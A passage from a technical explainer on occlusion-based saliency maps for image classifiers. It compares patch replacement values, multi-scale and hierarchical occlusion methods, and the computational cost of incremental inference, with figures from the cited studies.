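For example, suppose that one pixel is hidden and one neighbour is visible, that pixels have a mean brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that neighbours have a correlation of 0.9. If the neighbour's brightness is 0.9, the hidden pixel has an expected brightness of 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.087, so nearly all the draws will be bright.

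Zintgraf and colleagues found that conditional sampling produced maps more concentrated on the object. In a photograph of a saxophone, marginal sampling, unlike conditional sampling, gave high importance to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. They saw no significant difference when they drew more than ten samples. They judged the maps by eye, on images they chose to show a range of behaviour.

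The method also changes what the map means, because a region scores highly only if it matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from its neighbours. The middle of a large black nose is easy to predict, so it may get a low score even if the classifier relies on it. The model that fills the patch uses only a border two pixels wide, which gives some information about colour and texture but very little about whether the patch covers an eye. Its samples are therefore plausible as texture but not as parts of an animal.

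### Filling the patch with a generated image

A generative inpainting network, or inpainter, can fill the patch with content based on the rest of the photograph. Agarwal and Nguyen kept their 29-pixel patch and stride of 3, but at each position they replaced the gray with content generated by an inpainter called DeepFill-v1. They tested this on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes, using an inpainter trained on the same collection as the classifier.

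Lower values are better on every row of this table:

| Measure | Gray patch | Inpainted patch | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error, ImageNet | 41.9% | 38.95% | 39.7% with the whole image as the box |
| Deletion score, ImageNet | 0.1996 | 0.1769 | 0.2083 for random maps |
| Deletion score, Places365 | 0.2560 | 0.1944 | 0.2151 for random maps |

Inpainting improved all three results, as well as a measure of how well the classifier recognises the most important rectangle on its own. The gains look more modest next to the comparison column. The gray maps located objects less accurately than a box around the whole image, and on Places365 they had a worse deletion score than random maps. The inpainted maps barely beat the whole-image box, and they do not beat it if we use the paper's second figure for that box, 38.56%.

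Agarwal and Nguyen tested sensitivity to patch size on 1,000 random photographs from each collection. They mapped each photograph with the same five patch sizes as Bansal and colleagues and compared all ten pairs of maps. Maps made with inpainted patches agreed more closely than maps made with gray ones on SSIM and on a measure based on the edges in the map. On Spearman's rank correlation, the two kinds of map agreed about equally well.

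That exception matters because inpainting tends to make the drops smaller, which can raise SSIM by itself. Rank correlation does not depend on the size of the drops, and inpainting's advantage disappeared on that measure. The edge measure usually corrects for contrast, so smaller drops are a weaker explanation for its result. Inpainting seems to make maps somewhat more stable, but a map made with one patch size still needs checking against maps made with other sizes.

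#### The inpainter can put the evidence back

Unlike a gray patch, inpainting can restore the part of the object it is meant to remove. In a photograph of a freight car, a gray patch over part of the car lowered the probability from 0.832 to 0.391. When Agarwal and Nguyen used the inpainter, it completed the car, and the probability fell less. The smaller drop shows that the inpainter could work out the hidden part from the rest of the car, but the classifier may still have used that part in the original photograph.

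*Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes the same problem in a version of LIME. The irregular regions it covers often leave a thin strip of the object visible at the border, which leads the inpainter to draw the object again. Widening the covered area by a few pixels hides the strip and makes a background fill more likely. This only helps when the area already covers nearly the whole object, and a sliding patch smaller than the object leaves much more of it visible.

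An inpainter's training also affects what it puts in the patch. Agarwal and Nguyen found that DeepFill-v1, which was trained to fill holes, worked well when the hole replaced a bird. When they instead used it to generate a background around a visible bird, it added feathers and beaks to the background. An inpainter trained on the same photographs as the classifier may also have learned the same associations, such as boats on water, and could reproduce the cue that the map is meant to test. Making the map therefore includes checking a sample of the filled images.

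*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) mentions medical studies that use inpainting to remove tumours or replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue. This makes the comparison with the original image more specific, because the new content represents the same patient without the disease rather than whatever fits the surroundings.

Realism alone is not a sufficient test of a replacement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) describes a reliability score that Bluecher and colleagues proposed in 2024. The score rates a replacement by how much of the classifier's confidence in the original class remains after occlusion. A replacement that confuses the classifier rightly gets a low score, but an inpainter that redraws the object, or a blur that barely hides it, would get a high one.

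### Recent evidence, by kind of method

Schlegel and Hänsch tested sliding patches on radar images of floods. Their network labels each pixel as water or background, so they measured how covering one part of the image changed the water probability over a chosen area. They compared five replacements: the lowest value in each channel, the mean of a class, random constants based on the surroundings, content from another patch, and the patch's own pixels in shuffled order. They also varied the size and shape of the covered regions.

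The different settings produced ambiguous and sometimes contradictory maps. For one radar image, the maps made with the lowest value, substituted content and shuffled pixels disagree, even though all three used the same medium-sized overlapping squares. Calm water looks dark in a radar image, so a patch filled with the lowest value may itself look like a flood. Shuffling keeps the brightness values and destroys only their arrangement, so it tests the effect of the arrangement instead.

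Much of the other recent work concerns gradient methods, which do not cover squares of the image. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues tested different starting images, or references, for Integrated Gradients on three medical datasets (*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, 2025). They point out that low values can themselves be the sign of disease, such as the absence of the normal pressure wave in recordings of the oesophagus. A black reference matches the diseased region, so the method assigns that region no importance.

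Their solution is to generate a healthy version of the same scan and use it as the reference. The reference must have a nearly neutral class score, look like a real scan and stay close to the original. These references gave more faithful results than zeros, blur or noise on all three datasets. They also built an artificial dataset in which they knew the perfect healthy version, and the heatmaps got gradually worse as the reference differed more from it.

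The point about matching values also holds for occlusion maps, but the measured improvements may not carry over. Integrated Gradients fades the whole image in from the reference and never creates a sharp-edged square, so the study does not test whether a patch of healthy tissue would improve a sliding-patch map.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, found much less sensitivity to colour. They tried twelve reference images with their own gradient method on two networks. For zeros, ones, a random colour, and the mean or median of each channel, the average scores for how well the maps ranked the pixels were within 0.7% of one another on the transformer EVA-02 and within 4% on ResNet101. With a Gaussian noise reference, the overlap between the heatmap and the object fell from 0.132 to 0.032 on EVA-02, but only from 0.162 to 0.158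 on ResNet101.

The colour of an occluding patch may still matter despite this result. The linear formula for the drop contains the occluder value, but Myana and colleagues tested a method that divides changes in the score according to the size of the gradients, and its formula does not include that value. Individual maps can also change while average scores stay the same.

### Is any value neutral?

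A neutral value would have to remove the evidence and add nothing. One test is to fill the whole image with the replacement and check that the class score falls to chance. Blur fails this test, with an average probability of 0.32. A flat colour may pass for one class and fail for another, since the classifier has to produce some prediction for a blank gray image. Even a flat colour that passes can affect the score when it covers only part of a photograph, because the patch then creates edges.

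No replacement described here satisfies both conditions for every image and classifier. It makes more sense to treat each one as a different question:

- A flat colour tests whether the score would survive if someone painted over this region.
- Blur tests whether the classifier needs the fine detail.
- Shuffled pixels test whether it needs the arrangement, given the same colours.
- Conditional sampling and inpainting test whether the region tells the classifier anything that the surroundings do not.
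- Healthy tissue tests whether it relies on the signs of disease.

Schlegel and Hänsch cite a study by Mamalakis and colleagues of climate models that reaches a similar conclusion for the attribution methods Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Different reference values brought out different aspects of what the model had learned, so the scientific question should determine which value is used.

Repeating an occlusion map with two or three replacements that fail in different ways shows how much the choice of replacement matters. For a photograph, the dataset mean, blur and inpainting are a good set. For a scan in which dark areas may indicate disease, the set should include both a dark and a bright value. The patch size, stride, starting point and colour scale stay fixed, so that only the replacement changes. If a replacement involves random draws, repeating the map with new draws shows how much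 of the difference between maps comes from chance.

A region with a large drop under all the replacements is good evidence that the classifier relies on something there. The disagreements need more work:

- If the drop is large with gray and small with inpainting, either the classifier reacted to the square or the inpainter restored the evidence. The filled image usually shows which. If the object is back, a patch large enough to hide all of it is a better test.
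- If the drop is large with gray and small with blur, the classifier may need only the colour or coarse shape of the region, which blur preserves.
- If the drop is large with black and small with white, the colour of the patch is affecting the result, and neither map alone is enough to show that the region matters.

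## Maps that combine several patch sizes

Bansal and colleagues found no single patch size that suited both of the tennis balls they tested. A multi-scale map avoids the need to choose one size by combining several. One design makes a complete map at each size and averages the maps. The other starts with large patches and uses smaller ones only where the large ones lowered the score.

### Averaging complete maps

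Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2018), in *Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning of Neural Activity and Visual Features*, used the first design to study brain recordings. They trained two networks to give a high compatibility score to a photograph and the recording of a person looking at it. To find which parts of the photograph mattered, they set a square around each pixel to zero and measured how far the score fell. They repeated this with squares 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 and 65 pixels wide and added up the six drops at each pixel.

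Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, applied the same procedure to judgments of authenticity. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how real they looked. They left six pretrained image networks unchanged and trained a small add-on for each to predict the average rating on a scale from 0 to 100. They trained ten versions of each add-on, with different random starting weights and image splits, which gave 60 models.

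For the maps, they used patches of 3, 17 and 65 pixels, a stride of 1 and an occluder value of zero. The value at each pixel is the plain average of three drops:

importance = (drop₃ + drop₁₇ + drop₆₅)/3

The model outputs an authenticity rating rather than a class, so a drop of 5 means that the predicted rating fell by 5 points. No softmax flattens the response, and no rival class can explain a negative drop, which means that the rating rose when the region was covered. But a large blank square may itself make the image look less real, which could lower the rating wherever the square is placed. The average would then include that effect at every pixel.

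The colours can also be misleading. Re Depaolini and Hasson rescaled each map to run from −1 to 1 by its minimum and maximum, and read red as raising the rating and blue as lowering it. The usual formula for this sets the middle of the range to 0, whatever its original value. If the averaged drops run from −2 to 10 points, the middle is 4, so a region with a drop of 3 comes out blue even though it raised the rating.

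#### What the 2026 study found, and with which method

Re Depaolini and Hasson asked whether models that predict people's ratings do so for the same reasons. They compared multi-scale masking with LIME and the gradient-based Grad-CAM.

| Comparison | Multi-scale masking | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained versions of one network | Not measured | Average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 | Average correlations of 0.76 to 0.88 |
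| Different networks | Near zero on average, 0.35 for VGG-16 and VGG-19 | Low to moderate | Low, highest for the two VGG networks |

The evidence that explanations are stable within a network therefore comes only from Grad-CAM and LIME. Multi-scale masking supports only the finding that different networks give different explanations, although for some images its maps agreed across networks, with correlations above 0.5.

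Without using heatmaps, Re Depaolini and Hasson also found that the two VGG networks predicted authenticity almost entirely by tracking image quality, which the same raters had scored separately. After they removed the part of the authenticity ratings that quality could account for, the ratings' correlation with the networks' predictions was 0.01 for one network and 0.03 for the other.

The near-zero agreement between networks is hard to interpret because the table doesn't compare multi-scale masking maps from different versions of the same network. If those maps also differed greatly, the disagreement between networks could come largely from retraining. For Grad-CAM, the researchers reduced the effect of any one training run by averaging the maps of all ten versions of a network before comparing networks, but for multi-scale masking they used one version of each. They left out the same-network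 comparison because of the computation required. At stride 1, an image 224 pixels wide has 50,176 patch positions per size, so one map takes 150,529 forward passes and 60 models take about 9 million. They estimated the time at around two hours per image.

Re Depaolini and Hasson made masking maps for the averaged prediction of all 60 models, but only for a small sample of images. The averaged prediction matched people's ratings better than any single network did. They observe that the maps appear to separate the parts of an image that raise the rating from those that lower it, but they did not measure this.

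### How much each patch size counts

In an equally weighted average, patch sizes that produce larger drops have more influence. Suppose the drops at one pixel are 0.001 with the 3-pixel patch, 0.02 with the 17-pixel patch and 0.40 with the 65-pixel patch. Their average is 0.14, and 95% of it comes from the largest patch. Leaving out the smallest patch would only reduce the sum from 0.421 to 0.420.

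A linear score produces drops like these when the evidence is spread evenly. The three patches cover 9, 289 and 4,225 pixels, so if every pixel contributes the same amount, the largest patch accounts for 93% of the total. With the six sizes that Palazzo and colleagues used, the largest patch accounts for 74%. They describe their result as a normalised sum, but they normalised the total for each image, not the separate maps, so the large patches still carried more weight.

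Re Depaolini and Hasson suggest that agreement between networks is low because masking assigns values pixel by pixel, with much less smoothing than Grad-CAM. But two neighbouring 65-pixel patches share 98% of their pixels, so if the largest patch supplies most of the average, the map should already be fairly smooth. Fine detail would then be a less convincing reason for the disagreement.

Other ways of combining the maps can change which region ranks highest. Pixels A and B are in the same image. Pixel A is in the middle of a small, distinct cue, and its drops at the three patch sizes are 0.01, 0.15 and 0.20. Pixel B is inside a large object and has the drops from the example above. The third row of the table assumes that the larger of the two drops at each size is the highest value on that size's map.

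| Rule | Pixel A | Pixel B | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.12 | 0.14 | A drop counts the same however much of the image the patch hid |
| Divide each drop by the patch area, then average (per 1,000 pixels) | 0.56 | 0.09 | Evidence adds up pixel by pixel |
| Divide each map by its highest value, then average | 0.83 | 0.41 | Every patch size found something equally important |
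| Take the largest drop | 0.20 | 0.40 | The size with the strongest effect is the right one |

The plain average and the maximum rank B first, while the other two rules rank A first. All four use the same forward passes.

Dividing the score drop by patch area works for a linear score but penalises large patches when the evidence is compact or redundant. If a 17-pixel patch hides an entire eye and a 65-pixel patch lowers the score no further, the larger patch gets about one fifteenth of the credit for the same drop. The division also multiplies drops from a 3-pixel patch, including any noise, by 469 relative to those from a 65-pixel patch.

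Normalising each map has a similar problem with noise. When the small patches have almost no effect, as with the large tennis ball, their maps are nearly blank. Dividing such a map by its highest value can make an accidental drop of 0.001 look as strong as a real drop of 0.40 in another map.

Taking the maximum favours large patches even more than averaging does. For a linear score in which no pixel counts against the class, a larger patch lowers the score at least as much as a smaller one centred on the same pixel. The combined map is then identical to the map from the largest patch, so computing the maps for smaller patches adds nothing.

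Showing the maps side by side requires no assumption about how to weight them. It takes more room and the reader has to compare the maps, but it keeps information that every combined map loses. An average of 0.14 can come from three drops of 0.14 or from the very unequal drops at pixel B. An average of zero can come from a region with no effect at any patch size, or from one with a drop of 0.10 at one size and −0.10 at another.

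### Searching from coarse to fine

Most of the 150,529 forward passes in the averaged design go to parts of the image that hardly matter. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, therefore test small patches only where larger ones had an effect. Their method, Hierarchical Perturbation or HiPe, works as follows on an image 224 pixels wide:

1. Divide the image into a grid. The number of cells per side is the base-2 logarithm of the image's shorter side, rounded up. Here that gives 8 cells of 28 pixels each.
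2. Slide a patch of 2 × 2 cells across the grid, one cell at a time, and fill it with the mean of the pixels it covers. A 56-pixel patch has 49 positions.
3. Add each positive drop to the map at every pixel under the patch. Count negative drops as zero.
4. Set a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values on the map so far.
5. Halve the size of the cells and repeat steps 2 to 4, but skip every patch whose area contains no value that reaches the threshold.
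6. Stop when the number of cells per side would exceed a quarter of the image's width in pixels.

The search runs three rounds on this image, with patches of 56, 28 and 14 pixels. Without skipping, these rounds would take 49 + 225 + 961 = 1,235 forward passes, plus one for the intact image. Cooper and colleagues state that the smallest covered region is 4 × 4 pixels, but their stopping rule ends the search at 14-pixel patches here and at 8-pixel patches on an image 256 pixels wide.

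The threshold adapts to each image, so the user does not have to set it, but it depends heavily on the strongest region. If the map runs from 0 to 0.8 after the first round, a second region at 0.35 falls below the threshold of 0.4 and gets no finer patches. Its coarse value stays on the map as a faint block. Cooper and colleagues chose this rule because it narrows the search quickly when only a small part of the image matters. They compared it with a threshold at the mean on artificial images, using a model that adds up the pixel values, and their rule produced comparable maps with fewer patches. Regions do not interact in such a model, so it is an easy case for the method.

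The rule is also biased against the border. Step 3 adds the drops from overlapping patches without averaging them, and a cell in the middle of the grid lies under four patches, an edge cell under two and a corner cell under one. If all 49 patches lowered the score by 0.1, the map would show 0.4 in the middle, 0.2 along the edges and 0.1 in the corners. The threshold would be 0.25, so the next round would skip every patch that lies entirely within the outer 28 pixels.

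#### Reported speed and accuracy

Cooper and colleagues tested HiPe with a ResNet-50 on two public photograph collections, COCO and VOC. They compared it with two other methods that need only a classifier's inputs and outputs. RISE averages thousands of random masks, and Extremal Perturbation searches for the area whose removal changes the score most. The pointing game counts how often the highest point of a map falls inside the named object's outline.

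| Measure | HiPe | RISE | Extremal Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, COCO | 54.6% | 55.6% | 55.7% |
| Pointing game, VOC | 85.6% | 88.9% | 86.3% |
| Insertion score, COCO (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Deletion score, COCO (lower is better) | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Seconds per map, COCO | 0.94 | 25.87 | 53.4 |

HiPe was about 27 times as fast as RISE on COCO, with slightly lower pointing accuracy, a better insertion score and a worse deletion score. Cooper and colleagues took the other methods' pointing results from earlier papers, so differences of about one percentage point may be due to differences in set-up. Grad-CAM did better than HiPe in the pointing game on both collections and took 0.03 seconds, but it needs access to the network's internals.

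The HiPe paper reports running times but not the average number of forward passes. RISE used 8,000 masks by default, so the times imply that HiPe needed roughly 300 forward passes per image, if a pass takes equally long in both programs.

Filling each patch with its own mean improved HiPe's pointing accuracy by around one percentage point compared with using zeros or blur. But this fill hardly changes an evenly coloured region such as a clear sky, so the search may skip that region in later rounds.

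*H²O* (Pommé, Bourqui and Giot, 2023) also builds a heatmap by hierarchical occlusion. *Explaining with trees* (2024) replaces the square grid with a tree of image regions, in which small regions merge into larger ones. The method occludes every region in the tree and checks how persistent the effect is across levels, so it does not skip a region because of a weak result at a coarser level.

### What a coarse-to-fine search misses

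Suppose a photograph shows two dogs in opposite corners, and either one is enough for the full score. A patch over one dog leaves the other visible, so covering either dog doesn't lower the score. If one patch over the lawn lowers the score by 0.04, the threshold is 0.02, and HiPe places all its finer patches on and around the lawn and never covers the dogs again.

If covering the lawn had no effect either, the whole map would be zero after the first round. The threshold would also be zero, so every region would reach it and the search would skip nothing. But even a faint response elsewhere raises the threshold above zero, and the search then skips the dogs.

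An ordinary occlusion map would also miss the dogs, because its patch never covers both at once. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a microwave and an oven whose combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. They note that RISE can detect such cases because its random masks hide several regions at a time.

Starting with large patches helps when the redundant cues are close together. If a 56-pixel patch hides both cues but a 28-pixel patch hides only one, the first round produces a large drop in the class score and the second produces none. The map marks the right area, but only coarsely. The search can miss redundant cues that are too far apart for the largest patch to cover both.

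Skipping regions where a large patch causes no drop in the score can miss cues whose effects cancel. Suppose a 56-pixel patch covers one cue that raises the score by 0.3 and another that lowers it by 0.3. The drop is zero, so the search skips the region, although a complete map with 14-pixel patches would have shown both cues.

### Are multi-scale maps steadier?

None of these studies measured whether a multi-scale map changes less than a single-size map when its settings change. Palazzo and colleagues compared their maps with where people looked, scoring each map by its average value at the points people fixated, in standard deviations above the map's mean. The version based on brain recordings scored 0.942, and a version based only on an image classifier scored 0.495. Both versions used all six patch sizes, so the gap reflects the use of brain recordings, not the combination of sizes. Re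 Depaolini and Hasson show no single-size maps beside the averaged ones, and Cooper and colleagues left ordinary sliding occlusion out of their benchmarks.

The arguments for multi-scale maps so far are that users don't have to choose a single patch size and that HiPe is fast. Plain averaging may not make the maps much less sensitive to patch size. If the largest patch contributes 93% of the average, changing its size should alter the result almost as much as it alters a single-size map.

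Two averages of three maps each correlate at 0.67 if they share two maps, even when the individual maps are unrelated, provided the maps have equal variance. A fair test of whether combining patch sizes helps would therefore use sets with no size in common, such as 5, 17 and 53 pixels against 9, 29 and 65. If combining sizes helps, those two averages should agree better than the 53-pixel map agrees with the 65-pixel map.

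## What a map costs in computation

The computation needed for an occlusion map is the number of forward passes multiplied by the computation per pass. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 29-pixel patch with a stride of 3 has 66 positions per side, or 4,356 in total. At a stride of 1, it has 196 per side, or 38,416 in total, nearly nine times as many. Halving the stride roughly quadruples the count because the patch takes smaller steps both across and down. Patch size matters much less. At a stride of 3, a 5-pixel patch has 5,476 positions, only 26% more than a 29-pixel patch.

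### Larger images and three-dimensional scans

A larger image requires more passes, and each pass takes more computation. In a convolutional network, doubling the image's width and height makes the filters visit four times as many positions, so each pass takes about four times as much computation. The total grows even faster for three-dimensional scans, because the covering box also moves through the depth. In each case, the table sets the computation for the smaller input to 1.

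| Input | Patch or box | Stride | Positions | Cost per pass | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 image | 29 | 3 | 4,356 | 1 | 1 |
| 448 × 448 image | 29 | 3 | 19,600 | 4 | 18 |
| 448 × 448 image | 58 | 6 | 4,356 | 4 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 × 128 scan | 16 | 4 | 24,389 | 1 | 1 |
| 256 × 256 × 256 scan | 16 | 4 | 226,981 | 8 | 74 |
| 256 × 256 × 256 scan | 32 | 8 | 24,389 | 8 | 8 |

If the patch and stride grow with the image, the patch hides the same share of the scene as before, and the total computation grows only as fast as the computation for one pass. Keeping the patch at 29 pixels on the larger image takes over four times more computation and tests smaller parts of the scene, so it is worthwhile only if those parts are of interest.

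In a vision transformer, doubling the image's width and height quadruples the number of tokens and multiplies the number of token pairs by 16, but the work on pairs is a small part of the total at these sizes. A ViT-B/16 pass therefore needs about 4.5 times as many multiplications, and a map with the same occlusion patch and stride would need about 20 times as many.

At a stride of 1, the smaller scan in the table would take over 1.4 million passes, so large strides are hard to avoid in three dimensions. Herzog and colleagues used strides of 10, 10 and 3, which cut the number of positions by a factor of about 300.

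### A finer grid does not give finer detail

The stride sets how many values the map contains, while the patch size limits how small a detail it can show. For example, suppose a linear score depends on two pixels 10 pixels apart in the same row. A 29-pixel patch covers at least one of them at 39 positions along that row and both of them at 19. The map therefore shows one broad bright area with a brighter middle. Reducing the stride from 3 to 1 takes nine times as much computation and locates the edges of that area more precisely, but it does not split the area in two, as a patch narrower than 10 pixels would.

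A smaller patch needs a smaller stride to keep the same proportional overlap between positions, so finer detail takes much more computation. With the stride fixed at a quarter of the patch size, halving the patch roughly quadruples the number of positions. In the four-size procedure recommended earlier, which uses patches of 16 to 128 pixels, the 16-pixel patch accounts for 2,809 of the 3,571 occluded images. The 128-pixel patch accounts for only 16, so adding a large patch to an existing map takes almost no extra computation.

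### Running times, old and new

Running times depend on the hardware, and published figures soon become outdated. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (Zhou and Kainz, 2018) reports forward-pass times on a Tesla K80, a graphics processor (GPU) from 2014. A batch of 160 images took 0.34 seconds with the small network AlexNet and 3.3 seconds with VGG-16. At those speeds, 4,356 passes would take about 9 seconds with AlexNet and 90 seconds with VGG-16.

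They also estimated the time for prediction difference analysis, Zintgraf and colleagues' method, which fills each patch with ten different samples. For one image with VGG-16, they estimated 501,760 passes taking about 172 minutes, plus about five minutes to draw the samples. They counted one patch position per pixel, but a 10-pixel patch has only 215 possible positions along each side of the image, which would reduce the passes to 462,250 and the time to 159 minutes.

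By 2021, the same kind of work was much faster. Cooper and colleagues reported a running time for RISE that works out to about 310 images a second with a ResNet-50. At that rate, 4,356 passes take 14 seconds.

*Beyond Occlusion* (2025) tested explanation methods on microscope slides of prostate tissue, which are so large that the classifier examines them in tiles. Occlusion took 1.06 seconds per tile and 26.87 minutes per slide, which implies about 1,500 tiles per slide if they ran one after another. It used about 36 GB of GPU memory. The other methods tested need only a single pass per tile, which makes them far more practical for a pathologist waiting for the result.

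For an ordinary photograph, computing time is no longer a good reason to skip checks on the settings. Making maps of one photograph with four patch sizes and three flat colours takes 10,714 passes through the classifier, or about 35 seconds at 310 passes a second. The same checks on all 1,735 photographs in the study by Bansal and colleagues would take nearly 17 hours. Inpainted patches take longer because a generative network must also run at every position.

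### Reusing what the patch leaves unchanged

Two images with the patch in different places share most of their pixels, but an ordinary program processes each one from scratch. *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations* (Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou, 2019) presents Krypton, a tool designed to avoid this repetition. Krypton is based on a database technique that updates the stored answer to a query after a small change in the data, instead of running the whole query again.

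Krypton applies the idea to a convolutional network, a technique called incremental inference:

1. Run the intact image through the network once and store the output of every layer.
2. For a given patch position, calculate which rectangle of each layer's output the patch can affect.
3. Take the stored input of the first layer around that rectangle, including the margin that the filters need, and paste in the occluded pixels.
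4. Apply the layer to this small piece only. The result is the changed rectangle for the next layer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 through the convolutional and pooling layers.
6. Before a fully connected layer, which combines all the values of its input, paste the changed rectangle into the stored output and run the layer in full.
7. Process many patch positions together in a batch, all using the same stored outputs.

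Incremental inference produces the same map as full recomputation, so conclusions drawn from the map don't change. But it requires access to the network's layers, so it loses one advantage of ordinary occlusion, which needs only the network's inputs and outputs.

#### How the changed region grows

Each filter that overlaps a changed cell produces a changed output, so the rectangle gets wider from layer to layer. If a filter is K cells wide and moves S cells at a time, then

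changed width after the layer = ceil((changed width before + K − 1)/S),

where ceil means rounding up, and the width cannot exceed that of the layer itself. VGG-16 makes a good example because its design is regular. It has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, with filters 3 cells wide, and a pooling layer after each block halves the width. A 16-pixel patch grows to 18 cells after the first layer and 20 after the second. Pooling, with K = 2 and S = 2, reduces this to 11. The table continues the calculation for a patch in the middle of the image.

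| Block of VGG-16 | Width of the layer | Changed width at the end of the block | Share of the area changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 20 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 112 | 15 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 56 | 14 | 6% |
| 4 | 28 | 14 | 25% |
| 5 | 14 | 14 | 100% |

By the end of the network, a patch that covers half a per cent of the image has affected every cell, so an incremental pass avoids work in the early blocks. The first three blocks account for 61% of the multiplications in a full pass but only 13% in an incremental one. Across all the convolutional layers, an incremental pass reduces the count from 15.3 billion multiplications to about 2.2 billion, a factor of 6.8. With a 32-pixel patch, the factor is 5.2. A patch in a corner affects fewer cells, so it needs fewer multiplications.

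Nakandala and colleagues made the same kind of count for nine networks, using images 224 pixels wide. VGG-16 could save the most computation and DenseNet-121 the least, and most of the networks could save a factor of only two to three. Wider filters and larger filter steps reduce the saving because they make the changed region fill the layers sooner. Some networks also split into branches that later rejoin, and where the changed regions in two branches differ, Krypton recomputes the smallest rectangle that contains both, including some unchanged cells. Larger images would allow greater savings because the patch would take longer to affect a whole layer.

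#### Measured speeds

Nakandala and colleagues tested Krypton on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-6700 CPU and an NVIDIA Titan X GPU. They used a 16-pixel patch and a stride of 4 on three collections: retinal scans, chest X-rays and a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared Krypton with full recomputation in batches, which was already standard practice. The table shows how many times faster Krypton was, with ranges across the three collections.

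| Network | Exact, CPU | Exact, GPU | Approximate, CPU | Approximate, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 13.8 to 34.5 | 8.6 to 16.0 |
| ResNet18 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.9 to 14.8 | 3.1 to 6.2 |
| Inception3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 3.7 to 8.0 | 2.3 to 4.5 |

With the exact version, an Inception3 map took about 40% longer on the GPU than with full recomputation. Multiplications account for only part of the running time, and a GPU performs thousands at once, so skipping some may save little time if the GPU then has to wait for data.

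The first GPU version had this problem with all three networks. Before each layer, the program copied a different piece of the stored output for every patch position, one after another, which left most of the GPU idle and made the method slower than recomputing everything. Nakandala and colleagues then wrote a GPU routine that makes the copies in parallel, which produced the speeds in the table. Their method also needed up to 58% less GPU memory than full recomputation, because a batch holds one complete set of stored outputs and many small rectangles instead of many complete sets.

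An independent test found a similar difference between processors. In *Reusing Convolutional Activations from Frame to Frame* (Khachatourian, 2019), a small network with two convolutional layers processed frames from 24 Atari games and recomputed only the area that had changed since the previous frame. With the largest version of the network, the average time for 3,000 frames fell from 72.7 to 30.7 seconds on a CPU but stayed at 21.9 seconds on a GPU. With the smallest version, reuse increased the GPU time from 2.7 to 3.4 seconds. The gain was larger when less of the picture changed. In Breakout, where little changes between frames, the CPU time for the largest version fell from 64.9 to 7.6 seconds, compared with 21.4 seconds on the GPU.

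These tests are from 2019, and the ratios are unlikely to be the same on current GPUs. But it is probably still true that the number of multiplications saved sets an upper limit on the speedup, and that the actual speedup depends on how well the hardware handles small pieces of computation.

*Incremental and Approximate Computations for Accelerating Deep CNN Inference*, by Nakandala, Nagrecha and colleagues, is the longer version of the Krypton study. It extends the tool to any convolutional network written in PyTorch and also tests a small network that identifies activities from body-worn sensors. Incremental inference reduced that network's calculations by a factor of 5.6 and its CPU time by a factor of 3.2, but its GPU time stayed at 0.01 seconds because the calculations were so small that starting each one took most of the time.

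#### Mapping only part of the image

*Demonstration of Krypton* (Ordookhanians, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that lets users draw a rectangle on the image and map only that part. The running time is proportional to the number of patch positions, so the tool can predict it from earlier runs. A rectangle half as wide and half as high as the image takes about a quarter of the time.

Moving the patch only over a known object is useful for examining that object more closely, but it cannot show whether the classifier uses the object's surroundings, because the patch never covers them. The speed-up from reuse also shrinks when there are few positions, since the computation for the initial full pass is spread over fewer map cells.

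### Faster maps that are no longer exact

The speed-ups of up to 35 times come from adding two approximations to incremental inference. Both can change the map.

Krypton can stop the changed rectangle from growing beyond a chosen fraction of the layer's width. Cells outside the cap keep their values from the intact image, even though the patch should have affected them. This works because a change has most of its effect near the centre of the region. For example, after three layers with filters 3 cells wide, a change to one cell can reach seven cells, by 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes respectively. Keeping only the middle five cells preserves 25 of the 27 routes.

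Nakandala, Nagrecha and colleagues prove that in a one-dimensional network of n identical layers, the region a change can reach grows in proportion to n, while the region where it has most of its effect grows only with the square root of n. The proof assumes filter weights that are never negative and sum to one. Trained filters also have negative weights, so the result explains why a cap often works but does not guarantee that it will.

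In the VGG-16 example, a cap at half the layer width changes nothing in the first four blocks. In the fifth, it reduces the region from 14 cells per side to 7, which raises the overall saving from a factor of 6.8 to about 10.

To choose the cap, Krypton makes exact and approximate maps for 30 sample images and measures their similarity with SSIM. The user sets a target similarity, and the program picks the lowest cap expected to reach it. For a target of 0.9 on the retinal scans, this gave caps of 0.5 for VGG16, 0.7 for ResNet18 and 0.9 for Inception3. Similarity exceeded the target in 80% of the test cases and never fell more than 0.1 below it.

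**A coarse pass before a fine one.** Krypton first slides the patch over the image with a large stride, then repeats the process with the small stride only where the drops were largest. Unlike the hierarchical methods described earlier, it keeps the patch size fixed. The user chooses r, the fraction of the map to refine. If the coarse stride is S₁ and the fine stride is S₂, the number of passes falls by a factor of

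S₁²/(S₂² + rS₁²).

With a coarse stride of 16, a fine stride of 4 and a quarter of the map refined, this method needs fewer classifier evaluations than using the fine stride everywhere, by a factor of 256/(16 + 64) = 3.2. If a fraction r of the map is refined, the factor cannot exceed 1/r, which is 4 here, however large the coarse stride is.

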